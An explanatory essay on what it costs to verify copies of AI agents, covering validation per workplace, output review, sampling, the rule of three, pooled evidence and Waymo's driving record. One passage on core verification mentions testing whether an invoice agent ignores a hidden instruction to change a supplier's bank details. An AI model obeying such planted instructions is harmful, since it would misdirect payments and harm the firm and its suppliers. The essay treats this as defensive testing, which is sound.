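# How cheap copying of capable AI agents changes the economics of verifying them

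## What changes when a capable worker can be copied?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out multi-step work using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or an accounting program, and chooses its own next step within limits. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the developers' goal as a system that takes a general instruction, then forms and executes a complex plan by itself. Much of what agents do in late 2026 is ordinary office work. The examples in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, include filling in online forms, updating customer records and completing a US income tax return.

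An agent runs on a trained model, which is stored as a file of many billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights during training and leave them fixed until the next version. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run one copy or a million, and every copy of a version has the same weights. Evidence that an agent deserves trust is harder to reproduce than the agent itself, because workplaces differ in their data, tools, users and stakes, and an agent that does well in one may do badly in another.

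### What copies share and where they differ

Copies of one version have the same skills and the same flaws. If one copy tends to read 03/04 as the third of April when the supplier meant the fourth of March, every other copy will tend to do the same in a similar context. Copies differ in their deployment context, which is the task, data, tools, permissions, users and stakes around a copy at work. Their instructions also vary, since an operator usually places standing instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of the user's request. The software around the model varies too. OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra inside Codex, its own coding product, and the makers of Devin, another coding agent, built the same model into theirs.

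Some firms also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little more on their own records. Hadfield and Koh note that this changes the model's behaviour as well as adding firm-specific data. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the result is strictly a new version, and old test results only partly apply to it.

An agent that handles supplier invoices reads each bill, finds the matching purchase order and delivery note, picks the ledger account and prepares the payment. The example is realistic because bookkeepers and data-entry keyers were among the workers most exposed to automation in the OpenAI study behind Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). The exposed group already used AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as people in less exposed jobs. Two imaginary firms buy the same version of this agent.

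| | Building contractor | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same version | Same version |
| Volume | 400 invoices a month | 20,000 invoices a month |
| Awkward cases | Stage payments, with part of each bill held back until the building is finished | Credit notes, part deliveries, suppliers with several account numbers |
| Permissions | Prepares payments; a bookkeeper releases them | Releases payments under $5,000 itself |
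| Users | One bookkeeper who knows every supplier | A payments office of thirty people |
| A bad mistake | An unpaid subcontractor walks off the site | A fraudster collects many small payments |

### Cheap to run, but not free

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves no less for others, as with a recipe. Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, class trained models as non-rival because, once built, a model can serve one user or a million at little extra cost. In their comparison of capital, human labour and "digital labor", they treat the cost of replicating a person as infinite, since people can't be copied. They add that models remain excludable, meaning that the owner can keep users out through licences, subscriptions or access controls, and so can charge for something that costs very little to duplicate. *Human-Provenance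 Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) describes the same cost structure in terms of output, with a high fixed cost of development and training and a low, sometimes near-zero, cost for each further piece of work.

Duplicating a model's weights costs almost nothing, but a running copy occupies chips that could be running something else. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives rough figures in its 2025 essay *Train once, deploy many*. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, while a running instance needs only a few dozen. When training ends, the same chips can run copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expected for this reason that a developer could run millions of instances on the hardware that had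 trained the model.

Epoch AI models output with the production function f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where T is the computing used for training and I is the computing used to run the model. With training fixed, doubling I doubles both the number of copies and their output. More training can also make each unit of I more productive. Over a limited range, the two kinds of computing trade off against each other, and output becomes proportional to I × T^c, where c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is exactly 1, doubling both quadruples output, a return no employer gets from hiring twice as many people. However, the function includes everything the copies produce, and a firm can use only the output it has reason to rely on.

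The cost of running a copy depends heavily on the model and the job. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts the cost of an hour's worth of debugging at $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. Costs vary even more between models. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers a test in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest model, cost about $0.04 a task, while Claude Fable 5, which had the best score, cost more than $31. An invoice is probably a smaller job than one of those tasks, but if it cost as much, the hospital group would pay $800 a month with the cheap model and $620,000 with the expensive one. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) remarks that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

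Prices for a given level of performance are dropping faster than for any earlier transformative technology, according to a study summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that total spending is still rising because use is growing faster than unit costs are falling. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

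The possible number of copies is very large. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count each continuously running session as one agent. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They estimate that the hardware produced through 2027 could run leading models for as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. By comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion simultaneous sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. These estimates measure hours, and Li and Bye caution that the quality of the work varies.

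### One examination for every copy

A hospital that wants fifty more nurses must find fifty people who have each completed a course, supervised practice, an examination and licensing. The hospital then checks each nurse's references, pairs her with an experienced colleague for the first weeks, and learns over some months what she does well. Accountants go through a similar process. Because this evidence is specific to each person, what the hospital learns about the first nurse doesn't show whether the second is careful with doses. The expense recurs with every hire, but it also means that employers cannot add workers without gathering evidence about each of them.

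Copying breaks that link. A developer can examine one version of an agent and apply the result to every copy, because they are all the same candidate. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that clients can hire a single successful agent for many jobs at once, so an agent with a large lead in reputation may come to monopolise its trade. But the examination is evidence only about the conditions it covered. The contractor could double the number of copies working on its invoices without raising new questions about their skill, whereas even one copy at the hospital group raises several that the contractor's experience cannot answer.

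A nurse's examination also covers a small part of what she will meet at work. But examiners have long experience of how people who pass such examinations behave elsewhere, including whether they ask for help when a task is beyond them. Experience with AI agents is much shorter. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents may make systematically different errors from humans, and that researchers still understand poorly how agents behave in complex settings unlike those they were trained in. They suggest that markets may need a digital counterpart to occupational licensing for agents in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure. They also point out that agents lack the legal identity and registration that people and companies have.

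Published tests give some idea of how well a general examination predicts performance in a particular job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for digital work outside programming. They expected progress on the benchmarks to come with greater real-world usefulness, but judged the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Epoch AI then tested models on its own work, as a cautious employer might, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects judged to the standard it expects of staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models scored 65% on average and that the evaluation took more work than most standard benchmarks do. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2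 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capability, and none met the employee standard. One research organisation's tasks are a small sample, and the models may have fallen short because they lacked skill rather than because the setting was unfamiliar. Still, Epoch could not tell from a model's lead on the general index whether it was good enough for Epoch's own work, and had to do the extra testing to find out.

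### Verification and its parts

Verification, or checking, is all the work of establishing that an agent or a piece of its output is reliable. Core verification is the part done once for each version. For example, the developer of the invoice agent might run it on fifty thousand sample bills to see whether it reads totals correctly and whether it ignores a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. This work covers every copy at both firms.

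Neither firm can safely stop there. The contractor holds back 5% of each subcontractor's bill until the building is finished, and the developer's samples may not include any bills like that. An agent that hasn't seen this practice might pay the bills in full or flag every one as an error. To find out, the contractor runs the agent on last year's invoices and compares its payments with the bookkeeper's. Testing whether an agent does its job in a particular deployment context is called validation. The hospital group has to do its own validation, because a good result on stage payments is no evidence that the agent can handle credit notes.

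Validation measures how the agent performs on the day of the test. Later, suppliers may redesign their bills, the office may rewrite the agent's instructions, or the developer may replace the model. Monitoring means continuing to check the agent's performance after it starts work. The payments office might count supplier complaints each week and investigate when the number jumps.

Output checking means reviewing individual pieces of work, either all of them or a sample. The contractor's bookkeeper looks at every payment before releasing it. The hospital group, with fifty times the volume, reads every bill over $5,000 and one in fifty of the rest. That sample alone comes to nearly as many invoices each month as the contractor receives. Reviewing them can take skill. The Decoder reported that on the knowledge-work test, stronger models' failures were harder to notice than weaker models' failures.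 The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reviewer would catch only by piecing together several sources.

Checking will miss some errors, and liability is the legal duty to compensate for the losses they cause. Suppose the agent pays $4,000 to a fraudster posing as a hospital supplier. The loss might fall on the hospital group, the company that sold it the agent, the developer of the model or an insurer. Hadfield and Koh think new rules may be necessary, because few legal regimes hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or control. Liability can lead to more verification, because whoever expects to bear the loss has a reason to pay for checking.

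### The claim and the replies to it

A binding constraint is the scarce input that limits total output, so adding more of it would raise output, while adding more of the others would do little. The claim to test is that the costs of verification and liability, rather than agents' ability to do the work, will be the binding constraint on AI labour. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a formal version of this claim, in which the cost of automating a task falls while the cost of verifying the result rises. If the claim holds at the hospital group, managers will stop giving the agent new work once the payments office has no more hours for validation and review, even though further copies are cheap and capable enough to do the work.

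One reply is that checking gets cheaper too. As agents get better at handling invoices, they may also get better at reviewing them, and a second agent could read all 20,000.

Other sceptics expect something else to run short first, and computing is an obvious candidate. Li estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), but Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Skill may also remain the limit for longer than the claim allows, as it may have been in Epoch's tests. Or customers may not want that much more work done. Li and Bye treat the growth of demand as the key uncertainty in their forecast.

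These accounts make different predictions. If checking is the binding constraint, a cheaper way to review invoices would lead the hospital group to hand over more work, and cheaper chips would change little. If computing is the constraint, the reverse would be true.

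## Which checking costs fall as copies multiply, and which do not?

Whether checking limits the use of agents depends on how its cost grows as copies multiply. A simple illustration, with made-up figures, separates what a developer pays once per version from the costs that recur with each new workplace and each piece of work.

Total cost = T + V + mv + n(a + sr) + L

*T* is the cost of training the agent, and *V* is the cost of core verification. The agent works in *m* deployment contexts, and validation and monitoring cost *v* in each. It completes *n* pieces of work. Computing costs *a* dollars per piece, and reviewers read a share *s* of the pieces at *r* dollars each. *L* is the expected loss from uncaught errors. The developer usually pays *T* and *V* and recovers them through its prices, while the buyer pays most of the rest.

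The formula does not include the number of copies, so extra copies add to the cost only by doing more work, which raises n, or by working in more places, which raises m.

Economists have built similar accounts. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, spread a fixed training cost over many deployments, add the cost of running the agent, and adjust for the risk of errors, legal breaches and damage to reputation. The model takes those risks as given, so a firm in it cannot choose to spend more on monitoring.

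### The floor under the cost per context

Suppose core verification costs $10 million, and validation and monitoring cost $50,000 in each context.

| Contexts | Each context's share of V | v | Checking cost per context | Total for all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,050,000 | $10.5 million |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $60 million |
| 100,000 | $100 | $50,000 | $50,100 | $5.01 billion |

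As the number of contexts grows, each one's share of the core verification cost V approaches zero, but the cost per context never falls below the validation cost v. The share of V equals v at 200 contexts, and beyond that most of the money goes on validation. At 100,000 contexts, the developer could double its spending on core verification and still lower the total cost if the extra testing saved each buyer a little over $100 of validation.

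One validation, at a cost v of $50,000, covers a thousand copies working in the same context, which comes to $50 per copy. If each copy works in a different context, each needs its own validation, and the total rises to $50 million.

Some of v also recurs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for deciding whether an agent qualifies for a particular job. The result applies only to the agent, tools and population of cases tested. A firm that changes only its reliability target can recalculate from its old records, but if the agent, the tools or the cases change materially, it has to run the tests again. A developer that replaces its model every few months therefore imposes a recurring cost on its customers. That cost depends on how many trials each test needs, which can run into the hundreds.

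### Paying people to read the work

Output checking gets no cheaper per invoice as the volume grows. Suppose an agent uses $0.10 of computing to process an invoice, and a reviewer who costs $60 an hour needs five minutes to check it. The review costs $5.00, or 98% of the total, so even free computing would cut the total by only 2%. At 20,000 invoices a month, the hospital group would spend $2,000 on computing and $100,000 on review, which would occupy about ten people full-time.

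In professional work, too, checking an AI's output can cost far more than producing it. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on tasks from many occupations, found that experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, at a cost of $361, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5's attempts cost about $0.76 each, 474 times less than the experts' work, so review made up 99% of the cost of producing and checking them. After including review and the cost of redoing inadequate work, GPT-5 was only 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper than the experts, depending on how many attempts it got.

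GPT-5 is an old model now, but a better model's work does not automatically take less time to review. Lijo (2026) calculates from the same figures in *Counting the Bandages* that review time alone would have limited GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times, even if every attempt had been good enough to use. The comparison somewhat understates AI's speed-up, because *GDPval* leaves out the time that supervisors spend reviewing human work, and reviewers probably get faster as they learn what to expect from a model.

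### What a sample misses

The obvious way to cut checking costs is to read fewer invoices. Suppose the agent gets 400 of the hospital group's 20,000 invoices wrong, or 2%, and a reviewer spots every error in the invoices she reads.

| Share reviewed | Monthly cost of review | Review as a share of computing plus review | Wrong invoices that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100,000 | 98% | 0 |
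| 10% | $10,000 | 83% | 360 |
| 2% | $2,000 | 50% | 392 |
| None | $0 | 0% | 400 |

With a 10% sample, review is still about 83% of the cost, and nine errors in ten get through. The payments office can use the sample to estimate how often the agent errs, but it corrects only the errors in the sample. Compared with reading everything, sampling saves $90,000 and lets through 360 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if the average error costs less than $250. Part of that cost may fall on a supplier who has to chase a missing payment, and the hospital group may not count it. Lijo makes the same point about studies of time saved, noting that a worker who skips the checking looks faster because somebody else will spend the time later.

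An average also hides the rare, expensive case. If the office reads one in fifty of the bills under $5,000, a fraudster who submits ten bills for $4,000 has an 82% chance that none of them is read. Long documents pose a similar problem. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) tested partial audits on sets of claims already labelled true or false. The audits were least informative when a set was mostly correct with a few hidden errors, and those errors became easier to miss as the set grew. The paper recommends checking more claims in longer documents or limiting their length.

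Reviewers can also choose how long to spend on each draft. In Lijo's model, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed error takes up ten hours later. Checking therefore saves time if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. As the agent improves, a sensible reviewer spends less time on each draft, so the rate of missed errors stays at about 0.85% until the agent is good enough that its drafts don't need review. Better agents therefore reduce review time first and missed errors only later.

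However, the reviewer has to know the error rate. If more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong and she believes the error rate is a tenth of what it is, she saves about 12 minutes a draft but causes a net loss of more than half an hour once later repairs are included. The model assumes that the chance of missing an error falls steadily with time spent looking, which may not be true of errors that require unusual knowledge to notice.

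A firm can do better than checking a random sample if it knows which pieces of work are likely to be wrong. Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each of 16 agent systems stated its confidence in its answer, and the less confident answers went to a human reviewer. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. At $5 a review, the difference in review costs is $0.48 a case, nearly five times the $0.10 of computing in the invoice example.

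Targeting helped much less at the higher reliability target of 85%, where every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. This is partly because Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, rather than sending them to actual reviewers. With more accurate reviewers, a firm could reach 85% while reviewing fewer cases.

Firms that review selectively report larger productivity gains. For *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) interviewed managers about 51 successful AI deployments. The median gain was 71% where people reviewed only exceptions or a sample of up to 20%, compared with 30% where they approved every output. The firms themselves supplied most of these figures, and they tend to choose light review for high-volume work whose errors are easy to fix, so the type of review explains only part of the difference.

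### What laboratories and firms have spent

Few measurements of these costs exist, because most tests of agents measure only the agent's own performance. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) measured agents' running time and memory, and lists what a field study would have to add: human setup and supervision, correction, integration, maintenance and the harm from errors.

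*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, November 2026) describes one laboratory's checking work in detail. The researchers had agents repair faulty models of power converters, tune controllers and build new models from a specification. They ran most of the agents on a small machine of their own and metered it. Electricity was the smallest cost, followed by time and then labour, "which no meter records". The 882 runs with an energy record used 19.6 kilowatt-hours on the machine's processor, or about $3 worth at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. For every new type of task, before they could get the first comparable result, the researchers had to write a script that checked the results, set the criteria for a pass, calibrate both, and keep each run from reading another's answers.

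The researchers did not count the hours, so the ranking is their judgement, and a research group comparing models probably checks more strictly than a business would. Even so, the script shows how a firm can shift spending from one term of the account to another. Like the rest of v, it is expensive to write, but it then checks each run for almost nothing. The researchers could use theirs on about 2,000 runs across five families of converter tasks because a simulated converter either meets its numerical specification or does not, whereas someone checking whether a subcontractor has really finished the roof has no such script.

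The success rates also depended on the setup as much as on the model. The main local model passed 1 of 48 construction runs under one limit on output tokens, and 32 of 62 when the researchers doubled the limit. A buyer who changes such a setting cannot rely on the old result. The tests themselves needed checking too, because the agents exposed defects in the tasks that the researchers then had to correct.

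A business estimate gives a similar ranking. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) puts the yearly cost of running agents across a large organisation's software at €450,222. Computing makes up 7% of that, two full-time staff who govern the agents make up 60%, and logging, policy controls and simulated attacks make up the rest. The figures are modelled from assumed prices and staffing. They exclude the costs of connecting the agents to existing systems and building the tests, which vary too much between organisations for a general estimate.

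At the firms that Pereira and colleagues studied, 77% of the hardest problems managers named were in managing change, improving data or redesigning processes. Only some of this work of fitting an agent into a workplace is checking, and it can be hard to separate from the rest. One logistics company, for example, receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and telephone. Before its AI system could work, the company had to clear out most of its 750 invoice templates. Experienced staff then reviewed thousands of the system's outputs on top of their usual jobs and explained each mistake. The system went into use after eight weeks with 85% accuracy, and the number of people handling invoices fell from seven to two.

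AI developers are investing heavily in this kind of work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate deployment company with more than $4 billion of initial investment and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 specialists. The new company's engineers work inside each customer's organisation to "design, build, test, and deploy" systems that use the customer's own data and tools. By July, a second acquisition was bringing the total to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* mentions that Amazon's cloud business has announced $1 billion for a similar organisation. Neither company has said how much it will spend on testing, but both expect to send engineers to one customer after another, even though every customer can use the same model.

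### Who gets a well-checked agent first

If v is large and hard to avoid, agents should spread first where one validation covers a lot of similar work. Suppose a clerk at $60 an hour takes ten minutes to handle an invoice. An agent with full review costs $5.10 an invoice and saves $4.90, so a $50,000 validation pays for itself after about 10,200 invoices. The hospital group processes that many in about two weeks. The building contractor, with 400 invoices a month, needs more than two years, and the agent's developer will probably have replaced that version by then.

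Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, found a similar effect for another fixed cost, that of developing a sufficiently accurate system. They modelled when it pays to automate tasks that depend on recognising things by sight. When each firm had to bear the development cost itself, automation was worthwhile for tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for such work. The share rose sharply when all firms shared one system. They argue that this helps explain why early adoption is concentrated in large firms and standardised tasks. A shared service spreads the development cost, but the system still needs testing at each firm.

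Buyers also have a reason to make their workplaces more like those where the agent has already passed its tests. The logistics company did something similar when it cut down its templates, although its aim was to make the system work at all. The contractor could ask every subcontractor to bill on one standard form. That would move part of the cost of checking onto the subcontractors, who would have to change how they work, and no one's verification budget would include that cost.

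Small firms with unusual work are likely to wait longest for an agent tested on their kind of case, but they may start using one before then. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the falling cost of automation pushes firms to deploy agents without verifying them, so that hidden risks build up. The contractor is unlikely to spend $50,000 on tests to save a few hundred hours of a bookkeeper's time. It might instead try the agent on a few old bills and have the bookkeeper read every payment, at $2,000 a month. That is a reasonable substitute for validation while she reads carefully, but if she stops, the contractor has little else to rely on.

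The delay could be shorter if v falls with experience. OpenAI expects its engineers to learn which solutions work and carry them from one customer to the next. A company that sells accounting software to builders could validate the agent once on stage payments for thousands of contractors who use the same forms. The contractors would then count as almost one context, and each would pay a few dollars towards v. A firm whose paperwork is unlike anyone else's would have to pay all of v itself.

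## How much evidence does it take to trust an agent in a new setting?

The cost of validating an agent in a new workplace depends largely on how many cases someone has to check before the firm can rely on it. That number depends on how rare the firm needs failures to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose the invoice agent gets a fraction p of invoices wrong, and each invoice is an independent trial. The chance that it gets n invoices in a row right is (1 − p)^n. If a firm tests n invoices and finds no errors, it can rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

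(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has lost no patients in 100 operations can say only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

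A firm needs about 30,000 trials with no failures to show that the invoice agent fails less than once in 10,000 invoices. The hospital group receives that many invoices in six weeks, and the building contractor in a little over six years. At $5 a review, checking them would cost $150,000, three times the $50,000 assumed earlier for a whole validation. With $50,000, a firm could review 10,000 invoices, enough to show at best a failure rate below 3 in 10,000.

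One error lengthens the test to about 47,000 trials in all, because the bound after a single failure is about 4.7/n. Good agents will often make that error. An agent that fails once in 20,000 invoices is twice as reliable as the target requires, but has only a 22% chance of processing 30,000 without an error. For an agent that fails once in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The bound also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If 1% of the hospital group's invoices are credit notes, 30,000 clean trials include about 300 of them, and the bound for credit notes alone is 1 in 100. Similar cases are not fully independent either. An agent that reads one bill from a supplier correctly will probably do the same for the next thousand in that layout, so those thousand bills may provide only as much evidence as a few independent trials.

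### What evidence from elsewhere is worth

Suppose a hundred firms want to use the agent, and each wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If nothing learned at one firm applies to another, they need 3 million trials without a failure in total. If everything learned at one firm applies to the rest, they need 30,000 in total, or 300 each. At $5 a trial, testing costs $15 million in the first case and $150,000 in the second.

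Most cases fall somewhere in between. Partial pooling counts evidence from similar contexts but gives it less weight than local evidence. In a simple version, a trial at another firm counts as a fraction w of a local one. If all hundred firms run the same number of trials, each needs 30,000 ÷ (1 + 99w) trials.

| Weight of a trial elsewhere (w) | Clean trials at each firm | Clean trials at all 100 firms |
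|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,075 | 1,507,500 |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 275,200 |
| 0.5 | 594 | 59,400 |
| 1 | 300 | 30,000 |

Sharing trial results saves a lot of testing even when firms give little weight to trials run elsewhere. If a trial elsewhere counts for a hundredth of a local one, the firms need only half as many trials as they would without sharing.

The right weight for other firms' records depends on how much the agent's failure rate varies from firm to firm. Suppose the average rate is 1 in 20,000 in each of two industries. In the first, firms are much alike, and the standard deviation of the rate across firms is about a third of the average. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common modeling assumption, the agent's failure rate is below about 1 in 12,700 at 95% of these firms. A new firm in that industry could accept the agent without running its own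 trials.

In the second industry, failure rates vary more widely, with a standard deviation as large as the average. One firm in twenty would have a rate above 1 in 6,700. Knowing everything about the other firms is equivalent to exactly 20,000 clean local trials, and a new firm must run the remaining 10,000 itself. More testing elsewhere would not reduce that number, because the uncertainty is about how this firm differs from the rest. A fixed weight w therefore overcounts outside evidence once there is a lot of it.

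Measuring how much firms vary requires evidence from many of them. A million clean invoices from one hospital group provide almost no evidence of how hospitals differ, though they are strong evidence about that group. The new firm must also resemble the ones already tested. If no earlier customer made stage payments, the contractor can't use those customers' results to judge how the agent will handle them, no matter how many customers there were.

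### Waymo's record in cities and on freeways

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, publishes enough data to show how well evidence from one setting carries over to another. Its cars share one driving system, and each city is roughly a separate setting. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

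| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
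| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so pooling data from several cities helps predict its rate in a new one. Waymo would have had about six injury crashes over Atlanta's 8.6 million miles at its combined rate in the other four cities. It had about seven, and human drivers would have had about 56.

Waymo's record in Austin shows the danger of relying on a small amount of local evidence. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin result came from two crashes in about 555,000 miles (the mileage is from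 Collision Repair Mag), so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The much better figure in the table covers far more driving, but counts only injury crashes. In 2024, Waymo's record in other cities was probably a better guide to its safety in Austin than its record there.

Waymo still prepares for each city separately. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. Waymo's good record across cities comes from places that it chose and prepared for, and that get hardly any snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations.

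Waymo's performance on city streets has been a poor guide to its performance on freeways. Its cars had driven themselves on freeways for years before the company opened freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. The cars returned gradually from late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). By November, Waymo offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

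On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets. A week later, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the ban would last until Waymo showed that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company was still giving more than half a million rides a week on surface streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

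The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Waymo also says that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would have missed them anyway. The regulator was concerned with one kind of failure that had continued after Waymo's corrective actions. To show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 without entering any, and they may encounter few in ordinary freeway driving. Waymo could stage closures on a test track, but these would be weaker evidence than real ones if real road crews set out their cones differently.

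### Rare failures and large fleets

Copying lets an agent gather experience very quickly. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would need almost 21,000 years to cover the distance that Waymo's cars have driven. A clerk who spends ten minutes on each invoice needs 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to process 30,000 invoices. If a hundred hospital groups used the same agent, its copies would process that many in half a day.

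However, a large fleet also makes rare failures matter more. A clerk will probably never make a mistake that happens once in 10 million invoices, but the hundred hospital groups between them would see it about once every five months. If the mistake were serious enough, the agent's developer would want evidence that its rate was below 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 10,000, which would take 30 million clean trials.

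*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Showing that the fleet's death rate was 20% lower would take billions of miles, because a small difference is hard to tell from chance. The paper concludes that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

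Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, most of them as a commercial service, and its record shows why it is much easier to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers than its fatal ones. In the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo had 14 crashes with known nonfatal injuries, while human drivers would have had about 75. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but average human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over the same distance in the same places, so they would also have had a one-in-three chance of having none. At that rate, Waymo would have needed to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than people at avoiding them.

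Engineers met the same problem earlier with aircraft and other life-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that may fail at most once in 10 million hours or, under the strictest target, once in a billion. By the rule of three, meeting the strictest target requires 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also examined reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, and concluded that these models could not remove the need for excessive testing.

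*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also addresses a target of that kind, less than one failure in a billion hours. It argues that showing that software meets such a target is often harder than building software that does. In one of its results, someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a thousand hours without failing should expect only an even chance that it will run for another thousand. An engineer who wants to claim more needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system was built. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that combining such evidence with testing would be enough for the highest targets.

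A million copies of an agent could complete 3 billion hours of work in about four months. That may not overcome the obstacle Butler and Finelli described, because most of those hours would be real work for customers, and the evidence would arrive only after any failures had done their harm. The copies would also have to work in varied enough conditions, since a million of them doing the same task on the same data would provide little more evidence than one. And they share their flaws, so a single unusual input could make many fail at once.

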